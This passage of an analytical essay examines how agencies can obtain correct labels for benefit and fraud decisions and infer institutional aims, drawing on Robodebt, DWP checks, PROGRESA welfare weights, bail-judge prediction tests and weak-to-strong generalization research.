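Even a well-drawn sample needs correct labels, and the most direct way to get them is to have experts decide the cases again under the written law. In the example of 3,000 random checks, staff recorded 136 overpayments, but only 48 were real. Having experts reopen all 136 cases would reveal the 88 false findings at modest cost.

Missed cases are much harder to find this way. The other 2,864 files contain only 12 of them, so experts who reopened 500 at random would expect to find about two. An agency with a limited budget can so correct its false accusations fairly cheaply, but it will remain unsure how many cases it missed.

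Experts who know the original decision may defer to it, and those with a stake in the result may explain errors away, as reviewers of US food-stamp payments did. Experts should also record whether they used the evidence in the old file or new evidence. A claimant who supplies a missing payslip three years later may show that the refusal was wrong, even though the caseworker decided reasonably on the evidence she had. "Wrong outcome" and "unreasonable decision" are therefore different labels, and an agency that wants to predict need should use the first.

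Having two experts decide the same files independently can show how far the law settles the answer. Suppose each finds an error in 10% of cases and they agree on 90% of all cases. Then both find an error in 5% of cases and only one does in another 10%, so they agree on just a third of the cases that either considers wrong. More training might bring the experts closer, or the rule might allow both answers. If it allows both, forcing a single label on each case would hide a real disagreement about the law.

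DWP's review of more than 200,000 Carer's Allowance cases is producing fresh decisions, which could give an analyst corrected labels for carers who got into debt because staff didn't average their earnings. The review covers only this kind of mistake, so it provides no labels for carers who never claimed because the rules deterred them.

### Appeals

Appeals seem to provide re-decided cases without the need for further reviews. A tribunal is independent, applies the law rather than internal guidance, and often hears from the claimant in person. If it overturns a refusal, an analyst has good reason to change the label for that case.

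The difficulty is that not everyone appeals. In an invented example, an office refuses 1,000 people in each of two towns, and 300 of the refusals in each town are wrong. One town has a free advice centre, so 40% of the wrongly refused people there appeal, compared with 10% in the other. In both towns, 5% of the correctly refused people also appeal. The tribunal decides every appeal correctly.

| | Town with advice centre | Town without |
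|---|---|---|
| Refusals that were wrong | 30% | 30% |
| Refusals overturned | 12% | 3% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 77% | 46% |

An analyst who counts every refusal without a successful appeal as correct will think the office made four times as many mistakes in the first town as in the second. Using only the cases that went to appeal gives error rates of 77% and 46%, which are also wrong and again make the first town look worse. A model trained on either set of labels would direct corrections to the people who already had advisers.

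Appeals are more useful for finding faulty rules than for estimating error rates. When a tribunal overturns a decision because the agency misread the law, the agency probably made the same mistake in every similar case, including those nobody appealed, and it can search for those cases. Australia had this opportunity with Robodebt. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income couldn't by itself establish a debt. The government didn't appeal his decisions or change the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. An analyst would have seen a few reversed debts among hundreds of thousands that looked valid.

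### Computing entitlement from the rules

If the law is precise enough, an agency can calculate the label instead of asking an expert. In an approach called rules as code, programmers write benefit and tax rules as software that anyone can run on a person's circumstances. OpenFisca, which began in the French government in 2011, is a free tool for this, and the non-profit PolicyEngine has built on it to model the British and American systems. Such tools can store each rule with the dates on which it applied, so an analyst can calculate what someone was entitled to in March 2019 under the law at the time and compare the result with what the agency decided.

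A program can calculate average earnings for the hypothetical carer who earned £230 and £150 in alternate weeks, but the regulation leaves the choice of averaging period to a person. Over her two-week cycle she averages £190, under the £196 limit, so a program using that period would find her entitled. A decision maker who sees no recognisable cycle may use five weeks instead. If those weeks begin with a £230 week, they include three of them and she averages £198, which is over the limit. If they begin with a £150 week, she averages £182.

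A sensible design would apply every interpretation that the law allows to each case. If they all lead to the same label, the analyst can defend it. If they differ, she can send the case to experts or leave it out of the training data, though leaving out such cases would remove many people with irregular pay.

Other rules depend on facts that payroll records don't contain. A program can't determine from earnings data whether a carer spends 35 hours a week on care, whether two people in one house live together as a couple, or whether a claimant who missed a deadline had a good reason. It can only apply the rule to what an official has already decided, so any mistake the official made carries over into the calculated label. Deciding whether a claim was fraudulent also requires judging what the claimant intended.

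Writing the code takes a lot of expert time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. Georgetown University's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) tested this on the rules for food stamps and Medicaid in several US states. The models did better when the researchers gave them detailed instructions and a template, and when the policy's logic was simple. People still had to check the results. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme combined a language model with a program that applies formal logic, and tested the combined system on invented US tax cases with known answers. Translating the statute into logic beforehand, and showing the model examples of similar cases in the same form, greatly improved accuracy.

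Language models have improved a great deal since then, so they probably make fewer such errors now. But a mistake in the code is more dangerous than a caseworker's miscalculation of one claim, because it gives the same wrong label to everyone it applies to, and the labels will look consistent. Robodebt's software also applied a faulty rule, with correct arithmetic. Before an agency relabels a database with the code, it should test the code on cases that lawyers or tribunals have decided independently, including plenty with irregular pay.

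### The burden on innocent people

Random checks raise a moral problem because most of the people they burden have done nothing wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 3,000 includes 2,940 such people. DWP makes this argument for its advances model, saying that targeting the riskiest requests spares legitimate claimants, whereas asking everyone for full evidence would delay payments to people who need money quickly.

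Being reviewed can be a serious burden. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that DWP repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Those reviews were targeted, but a random one would have been no easier for her. An agency can exempt people whom a review might harm, or limit how often it reviews anyone, but it will then learn less about them.

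Targeting, however, spares few people compared with random selection. If a model is 2.9 times as good as chance and the error rate is 2%, 3,000 targeted checks would find 174 errors and burden 2,826 people whose claims were correct, only 114 fewer than random checks would. The burden also falls unevenly, because the model will tend to pick the same kinds of people every year, while a lottery spreads the checks across everyone. For advances, the typical burden is fairly light, since the median delay for flagged requests that staff later approved was one day.

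### Whether samples make risk measurable

*Automating Suspicion*, Amnesty International's report calling for a ban on risk profiling in social security, argues that random sampling removes only sampling bias. Inequality and institutional habits still shape how people behave and what officials record about them. On this view, no one can measure a person's risk of committing fraud, however the agency draws its sample, and statistical patterns should count as spurious unless a tested theory explains their cause.

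Amnesty International's main example is the risk score that the Dutch student grant agency DUO used. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that works with the government, tested the score's three criteria against data. It found no statistical support for type of education or age. Distance from the parents' home had predictive value, but Algorithm Audit judged it inappropriate too, because it was closely linked to migration background. Amnesty objected that the criteria should have been rejected without a test, because there was no documented reason for them. Algorithm Audit replied that its standard also requires a clear and substantive relationship between a criterion and the risk, so a correlation isn't sufficient.

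Amnesty is right that a random sample can't correct a biased label, as the 4.5% in the first example shows, but its claim that risk can't be measured is too broad. If the law is definite and the experts are careful, an agency can measure how often it overpaid people with irregular wages. That rate doesn't show what caused the errors or that any of those people is inclined to cheat, but the agency doesn't need to know either to decide where to recheck its arithmetic. It would need much stronger evidence to treat a particular claimant as a suspect. Data can also provide evidence against a profile, as in the Dutch test, where two of the three criteria failed.

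In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a related case against using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and make decisions about them. They found that their objections applied to all eight of the prominent systems they examined. Random samples would answer the objection that training data rarely match the people a model is used on, and fresh decisions would help with the objection that labels don't measure what matters. Neither helps much if outcomes are hard to predict, if people can't contest a score, or if a good prediction doesn't lead to a good decision. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone deploys it.

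There is strong evidence that people's lives are hard to predict. Amnesty International cites a 2020 collaboration in which hundreds of researchers used 15 years of social research data to predict six outcomes, such as eviction and school performance, and none of their models was accurate. But an overpayment has already happened, unlike an eviction years ahead, and a reviewer can often verify it from payslips. The objection therefore applies more strongly to child-protection scores and dropout predictions than to checks on past payments.

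DWP tells its critics that it has a duty to protect public money and can't do nothing, that the advances model beats random selection, and that a person makes every decision. The first point is hard to dispute, but random selection still involves checking requests, and Amnesty accepts it as an alternative to profiling. Based on DWP's own figures, if staff had checked the same number of advance requests at random, they would have rejected roughly 2,400 over three years instead of 7,000, and DWP would have lost at most about £3.3 million in direct savings. It would have gained an unbiased sample of requests, though the labels would still have been its own staff's decisions. The estimate leaves out deterrence, which may matter more than the direct savings. Organised fraudsters exploited the online system within months of its launch, and they might return if they learned that DWP had stopped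 looking for them.

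## Inferring what an institution intended

An agency can find out which of its past decisions broke the law by deciding the cases again. This doesn't help where the law leaves the choice open, for example when a programme has fewer places than eligible applicants and officials have to rank them. An analyst who wants a model to rank new applicants as the officials intended, without repeating their mistakes, has to infer the officials' aims from the old rankings.

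Researchers call this an inverse problem. Officials' aims, beliefs and mistakes combine to produce a decision, but the database contains only the decision.

### One ranking, two explanations

Suppose an office has 100 places on a cash-transfer programme, and 100 people from each of two groups apply. A transfer improves a person's life by 100 units in the first group and by 200 units in the second. The office ranks the groups equally and gives each 50 places.

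The office may value the second group's gains half as much, so that 200 units there count the same as 100 in the first group. Or it may value everyone equally but wrongly believe that a transfer brings everybody 150. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the values it puts on a unit of gain in each group, and let $\hat b_1$ and $\hat b_2$ be the gains it expects. If it acts on its aims and beliefs, an equal ranking shows only that

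$$w_1\,\hat b_1 = w_2\,\hat b_2.$$

Many other combinations fit. For example, the office might value the second group's gains at 80% of the first's and expect gains of 100 for the first group and 125 for the second.

A model that predicts the ranking will treat the groups equally whichever explanation is true. If the office values the second group's gains half as much, it loses nothing by its own standards, because any split of the places is worth 10,000 to it. If it values everyone equally, giving all the places to the second group would have produced 20,000 units instead of 15,000, so its mistaken belief reduced the total by 5,000. The office would want someone to correct the model only in that case.

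One response is to report every explanation that fits. *Revealed Information* (2024) considers an analyst who knows only how often a judge grants bail, and works out which combinations of preferences and prior beliefs about reoffending are consistent with the judge having some information about the risk. Another response is to collect evidence about beliefs directly. *Errors in Learning from Others' Choices* (2021) describes an experiment that recorded people's beliefs as well as their choices, because choices alone don't show whether someone believed the wrong thing or acted badly on a correct belief. Governments, however, rarely record what their officials expected a payment to achieve.

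### Finding the weights behind a ranking

If an analyst assumes that the officials knew the true gains, she can calculate how much they implicitly valued a gain to a person in one group relative to the same gain to a person in another. Economists call this relative value a welfare weight. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) estimates welfare weights for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997. The programme paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20, if they sent their children to school or took them for regular check-ups.

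Their method starts with an experiment in which the Mexican government introduced the programme in 320 of 506 villages in 1998, chosen at random, and made the other 186 wait until 2000. The researchers compared consumption per person, young children's sick days and older children's missed school days between the two sets of villages. They also estimated how the programme's effect varied with features such as income, indigenous status and the ages of the household's members. On average the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days slightly, with almost no effect on school attendance, but some families gained far more than others.

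The next step is to write down what the policy would gain by paying household $i$:

$$\Delta S_i = w(x_i)\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j\,\Delta v_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $\Delta v_{ij}$ is the estimated effect on outcome $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the importance of that outcome. The constant $\alpha$ is the value of paying the household regardless of the measured outcomes, and $w(x_i)$ is the welfare weight for a household with characteristics $x_i$.

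The researchers then look for the values of $w$ and $\beta$ that make the government's actual ranking as likely as possible. They assume that the ranking follows $\Delta S_i$ with some random error, so that household $i$ comes ahead of household $k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\Delta S_i}}{e^{\Delta S_i}+e^{\Delta S_k}}.$$

If paying one household is worth 2 and paying another is worth 1, the first has a 73% chance of ranking higher. The full calculation extends this to 7,767 households. It computes the probability that the top household would come first, then the probability that the next would lead those remaining, and so on down the list.

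A sufficiently flexible set of welfare weights could explain any ranking without reference to the programme's effects. To prevent this, the researchers assume that some characteristics affect how much a household benefits but not its welfare weight. They use the detailed mix of ages and sexes in each household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households are alike in everything that might affect their weights, but one gains more because of its members' ages and sexes, their positions in the ranking indicate whether gains influenced the policy.

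### The results for PROGRESA

The table compares the ranking with the welfare weights it implies. It also gives the weights implied by a revised poverty score from 2003 and those that 429 Mexican residents expressed in a 2023 survey. All the figures are on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no difference.

| Characteristic | Priority in original ranking | Implied weight, original score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' weight |
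|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than similar non-indigenous ones, but they also gained much more from the programme, especially in consumption, so the higher ranking doesn't by itself show favouritism. Once those larger gains are accounted for, the ranking implies that a given gain to an indigenous household counted about 16% less than the same gain to another household (95% confidence interval 4% to 20% less). Giving everyone's gains equal weight would have ranked indigenous households higher still and raised average consumption by an estimated 1.6%.

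The residents, by contrast, gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others. They broadly agreed with the policy about poorer families, although their answers varied so much that income may have had no effect on the weights they gave. The policy valued gains to families headed by someone better educated only about half as much as gains to others, while the residents' weights for the two groups differed by about 6%.

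The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret. Families choose how to spend the money, so $\beta_j$ measures how far the policy's valuation of an outcome differs from the family's own. The policy weighted consumption more heavily than families did. Health and schooling accounted for less than 1% of the programme's estimated value, although official documents emphasised both. The government may still have cared about children's health, since the weight would also be near zero if it trusted parents to make the right choices. The estimates for sick days are too imprecise to settle this.

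It may be that no one in the Mexican government decided to value indigenous families less. The ranking came from a proxy means test, and village meetings changed only a few of the results, so the priority for indigenous households could have come from a correlation between language and poverty in the data. The implied weights describe what the ranking did, and they might have surprised someone in the government.

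The officials may also have misjudged the programme's effects. Its designers couldn't have known these gains when it began in 1997, because the survey that measured them took place in November 1999. If the designers valued everyone equally but underestimated the total value of helping an indigenous household by about 16%, the ranking would look the same. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that a policymaker who saw the results could correct the policy.

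Even the sign of the weight on indigenous households depends on the assumptions. It becomes positive when the researchers measure consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or when they use only eligibility and ignore the rest of the ranking. In both cases it is small compared with what the ranking alone would suggest. The finding that these households' larger gains explain much of their priority is therefore more reliable than the finding that the policy disfavoured them.

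VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, proposes that governments and campaigners use the method to audit allocation rules. They would need credible estimates of who benefits, which usually require a randomised trial, and few fraud-detection or benefit-eligibility systems have had one.

An analyst can't avoid value judgments by aiming only for accuracy. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that maximising accuracy treats a correct prediction as equally valuable to everyone, much as exclusion error counts every missed household equally.

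### Testing for prediction mistakes

The PROGRESA method assumes accurate beliefs and solves for values. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) instead asks whether any reasonable values could explain a person's decisions if her beliefs were accurate. If none could, she has made what he calls systematic prediction mistakes.

A judge deciding whether to release defendants before trial may be more lenient towards young people, and she may notice things in the courtroom that nobody records. The test allows for both. The researcher chooses a few characteristics, such as race and age, that may affect the judge's preferences in any way. Everything else, such as a previous missed hearing, may affect only her prediction of whether the defendant will turn up.

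The test then looks for misrankings among defendants of the same race and age. Suppose a judge releases some defendants with a long record of missed hearings, and half of them fail to appear. Suppose also that at most 47% of the defendants with a better record whom she detains would have failed to appear. If she detained some of the first group and released the same number from the second, she could expect fewer missed hearings. No preference based on race and age would justify her actual choice, because the two groups don't differ in either.

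In symbols, let $x_0$ stand for the characteristics that may affect her preferences and $x_1$ for the others. Let $\mu_1$ be the failure rate among people she released and $\bar\mu_0$ the highest possible rate among those she detained. Her choices pass the test if, for every $x_0$,

$$\max_{x_1}\ \mu_1(x_0,x_1)\ \le\ \min_{x_1}\ \bar\mu_0(x_0,x_1).$$

The upper limit on the share of detained defendants who would have failed to appear comes from more lenient judges who are assigned similar cases by chance. Suppose a judge releases 70 out of 100 defendants, and 14 of them fail to appear. A more lenient colleague releases 90 out of 100 similar defendants, and 18 fail to appear. If all ten defendants the colleague detained would also have failed to appear, the total would be 28. Because the two groups are similar, 28 is also the most the first judge would have had if she had released everyone.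 Fourteen of the defendants she released failed to appear, so at most 14 of the 30 she detained, or 47%, would have done so. Unlike Arnold and colleagues' analysis of New York bail cases, this calculation doesn't require extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone.

Rambachan proves that some such restrictions are necessary. If every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's preferences, those preferences can explain almost any pattern of decisions. And if there is no limit on how the detained defendants might have behaved if released, the judge might have had perfect private information about whom to detain.

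Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013, 243,118 cases in all. Grouping defendants by every recorded characteristic would have left only about four in each group, so they used a model to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk.

| Characteristics that may affect a judge's preferences | Judges who failed the test |
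|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 32% |

These figures correct for the chance that some judges would fail by luck when the researchers tested so many. Without that correction, about half failed. The judges who failed didn't distinguish enough between high-risk and low-risk defendants. Their largest errors involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. When the researchers limited the test to defendants in between, every judge passed.

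A judge could also fail the test because the researchers were wrong about what she cares about. For instance, she might think detention does more harm to married defendants, and the data didn't include marital status. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their result as a joint test of her predictions and their assumptions about her preferences. Passing doesn't show that a judge predicts well either, because the test only catches mistakes too large for any preferences in the chosen class to explain.

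Judges' mistakes also don't establish that a model should replace them. By Rambachan's measure of the worst-case result for society, automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where these judges made mistakes, never did worse than the judges and sometimes did up to 20% better. Automating all their decisions did up to 25% worse than the judges under some assumptions about how harmful unnecessary detention is.

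The test would have much less power in a fraud office. Suppose one investigator checks 1% of a group, a colleague checks 5% of a similar group, and both find errors in 40% of the cases they check. The colleague has found errors in 2% of the second group, so, because the groups are similar, at least 2% of the first group should have errors too. The first investigator has found only 0.4%, so at least 1.6% of the people she didn't check have errors, and the true figure could be far higher. The test would show that she was checking the wrong people only if she also checked cases in another group and found errors in fewer than 1.6% of them.

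### Behaviour that fits any goal

Both methods assume limits on what officials could want or believe. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why some such assumption is unavoidable. The paper is about computer systems that infer people's goals by watching them, but its argument applies equally to an office.

They describe a person by a goal $R$, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, bias and incompetence. If $\pi$ is the behaviour, an explanation fits whenever

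$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any goal and any behaviour $\pi$, there is a planner that turns that goal into that behaviour, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever the goal is. Watching for longer doesn't help identify the goal, because this result holds even if the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

In the example with two groups, an office might produce the equal ranking because it wants one for its own sake and carries out its wishes perfectly. It might also want nothing and rank people equally out of habit, or want to do as much harm as possible but be so incompetent that it always does the opposite of what it intends.

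Scientists usually deal with such excess by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. "The office wanted to do exactly what it did" adds almost nothing to that description. An account that separates the office's real aims from its false beliefs and characteristic blunders contains more information, so it will usually be longer. And any account has an opposite of nearly the same length, in which the office has the reverse goal and always acts against it. (The argument depends on the choice of programming language, since someone could invent one in which the correct account happens to be very short. They argue only that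 reasonable languages won't behave like that.)

An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or rationality that can't be inferred from behaviour alone. In the two-group example, one added assumption is often enough if the office generally acts on its aims.

| Added assumption or evidence | What the equal ranking then implies |
|---|---|
| The office knew the true gains | It values the second group's gains half as much |
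| The office values everyone's gains equally | It believed that both groups gain the same amount |
| An honest internal forecast gave 150 for both groups | It values everyone's gains equally |
| After learning the true gains, it moved the second group up, and its values hadn't changed | It had previously underestimated the second group's relative gain |

In the second row, we can't infer from the ranking that the office expected 150, because the office would also have ranked the groups equally if it had expected 100 or 1,000 for both.

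Critics have replied that a similar argument would show that simplicity can't separate the laws of nature from the conditions in which the universe began, yet physicists seem to manage that. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, using theories of gravity, that a physicist who chooses between two theories with identical predictions loses nothing by picking the wrong one. The same is true of an agency that only wants to forecast its caseworkers' decisions. But if the agency wants a model to pursue the caseworkers' aims, the choice matters, because different explanations of the same past decisions lead to different decisions once the model stops copying the caseworkers.

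Others doubt that people have a goal of this kind at all, in which case there may be no correct answer to find by favoring simpler explanations. A more practical reply is that nobody studies a government only by watching what it does. Analysts can also look for evidence of its aims in its laws, memos and parliamentary debates, and they can ask its officials. This is right, but treating a memo as honest is itself one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind. It is weaker than assuming that every official always acts rationally, and analysts can sometimes check it against other documents.

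### Treating a stated objective as evidence

Even an honest statement of aims may be incomplete. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design, a method for this problem. They imagined an engineer who tells a robot to reach its destination and prefer dirt paths to grass, but has never considered that it might meet lava. A robot that takes the instruction literally has no reason to avoid lava. A robot using their method treats the instruction as evidence of what the engineer wanted in the places she had in mind, and remains uncertain about everything else.

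The method uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{aim}\mid\text{instruction}) \propto P(\text{instruction}\mid\text{aim})\,P(\text{aim}).$$

It assumes that designers tend to choose instructions that work well for their aims in the setting they have in mind. The chance that they choose an instruction rises exponentially with how well the resulting behaviour serves those aims.

Suppose a minister tells a benefit office to reduce overpayments. She may care only about saving money, or she may also want to avoid refusing people who are entitled, and an analyst initially considers the two equally likely. If the minister was thinking of claimants with steady wages, whom staff can easily check, a fuller instruction that also protected entitled people would have led to the same decisions. The analyst then learns nothing from her choice of the shorter instruction, and the probability that she cares about wrongful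 refusals stays at 50%.

Suppose instead the minister knew that many claimants had irregular wages and that the short instruction would lead staff to wrongly refuse many of them. Suppose also that each instruction scores two points higher than the other on the aim it matches. A minister who cared about wrongful refusals would choose the short instruction with probability $1/(1+e^2)$, or about 12%, and one who cared only about money would choose it about 88% of the time. Learning that she chose it lowers the analyst's probability that she cares about wrongful refusals from 50% to 12%.

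The same words are therefore stronger evidence if their author foresaw the cases a model will apply them to. If she didn't, the office using this method should be cautious. It could have the model decide claims from people with steady wages and send claims from people with irregular wages to staff.

The analyst still has to list the aims the minister might have and decide how carefully she chose her words. The method also assumes she is sincere. If she announced a programme to support carers but mainly wanted to cut its cost, treating the announcement as an attempt to describe her aim would mislead the analyst.

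### Learning from a supervisor who makes mistakes

Another hope is that a capable enough model will infer what the labels should have been. A large language model has already been trained on a lot of text about benefits, wages and law before it sees any of an agency's records. If it is then trained on caseworkers' decisions, it might learn to decide claims correctly rather than repeat the caseworkers' mistakes.

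Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this idea in December 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much stronger model on those. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

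$$\frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 76%, and a model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 80% of the gap between the supervisor and that model.

The strong models usually did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues improved the results by rewarding the student for trusting its own confident predictions over conflicting labels. With this change, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, recovered close to 80% of the gap on language tasks with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Larger students also agreed less with their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones, but those mistakes came from a small language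 model, and the researchers warned that future models might find human errors easier to imitate.

In administrative records, the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Suppose 20% of an agency's labels are wrong. If the errors are random, 80% of the labels for any kind of claimant are right, and a model that learns the most common label for each kind will be right about everyone whose entitlement follows from the recorded features. But if 20% of claimants have irregular earnings and the agency gets all of their cases wrong, the model that best fits the labels will copy every error and be no more accurate than the caseworkers. Robodebt's errors were of the second kind, because they followed from a simple formula that a strong model would easily learn.

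*Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025), by Chenruo Liu and colleagues, supports this concern. It examines supervisors that had learned misleading patterns from data with too few examples of a minority group. With enough labels from the supervisor, the student outperformed the supervisor when the minority's share was the same in the supervisor's training data and in the new examples. The improvement shrank, and could disappear, as the two shares moved apart. Rotterdam's training data, which contained far too few young people, had a similar mismatch. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped, but this would be risky where the student is confident because a false rule fits the labels well.

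An agency might instead have one language model relabel its old files and train another on the result. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that a strong model learns more from a weaker one when the two have learned different things, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. If both models make the same error in interpreting a regulation, comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

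### Institutions with several intentions

All these methods are meant to infer the aims of a single decision maker, but an institution may not have one set of aims. Legislators write a rule, managers turn it into guidance and targets, and caseworkers apply it to the people they meet. In Carer's Allowance, the written rule, the practice and the aim all differed. Caseworkers at the Texan job-training centre favoured less employable applicants, although the government rewarded the opposite.

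Björkegren and colleagues state that their method also works when a policy results from deliberation among several people, but the weights it produces in that case may not be ones that anybody holds. Suppose one official in the two-group example values everyone equally and would put the second group first, because its members gain 200. Another values the second group's gains at a quarter of the first group's, so they count as 50 to him, and he would put the first group first. They compromise by ranking the groups equally. An analyst who assumes the officials' beliefs are accurate will conclude that the office values the second group's gains half as much as the first's, which is neither official's view.

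Sometimes no set of weights fits an institution's decisions. Suppose three departments decide by majority vote who should receive help first. The finance department prefers carers, then pensioners, then students. The health department prefers pensioners, then students, then carers, and the education department prefers students, then carers, then pensioners. Carers beat pensioners, pensioners beat students, and students beat carers, each by two votes to one. Each department ranks the groups consistently, but the government as a whole has no consistent order of priority for a model trained on these votes to learn.

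Analyzing each decision maker separately avoids part of this problem. Rambachan tests each judge individually and lets their preferences differ, so he doesn't mistake a disagreement between two judges for an error by either. An agency could do the same with its caseworkers if it records who decided each case and assigns cases more or less at random. That would distinguish one caseworker's aims from another's, but it wouldn't show whose aims matched the legislature's.

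Some exclusions are also deliberate. The heavy auditing of people who claim the US Earned Income Tax Credit, for example, goes back to the political bargain of 1997. An analyst who retrained the audit model to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax might believe she was restoring the tax agency's true purpose, but some of the legislators who made the bargain would say she had overturned it.

Evidence that a policy was deliberate isn't a reason to keep the old model, because a deliberate choice can be unjust or unlawful. South Africa's government defended its online-only applications and its broad definition of income in court, and the High Court ruled against it. But a deliberate choice needs a different remedy from a mistake. Better evidence might change the minds of officials who refused people because they misunderstood how much a grant would help. Officials who refused people to save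 money could accept that evidence and still refuse them, so it would take a court, a legislature or an election to change the policy.

The distinction also limits what an analyst may correct on their own authority. In the earlier example, a carer who earned £210 for eight hours' skilled work still had ample time to provide 40 hours of care. A model that approved her would serve the purpose of the earnings limit better than the limit does. But it would also approve someone the written rule excludes, so the department would have to ask Parliament or ministers to change the rule before it could lawfully use the model.
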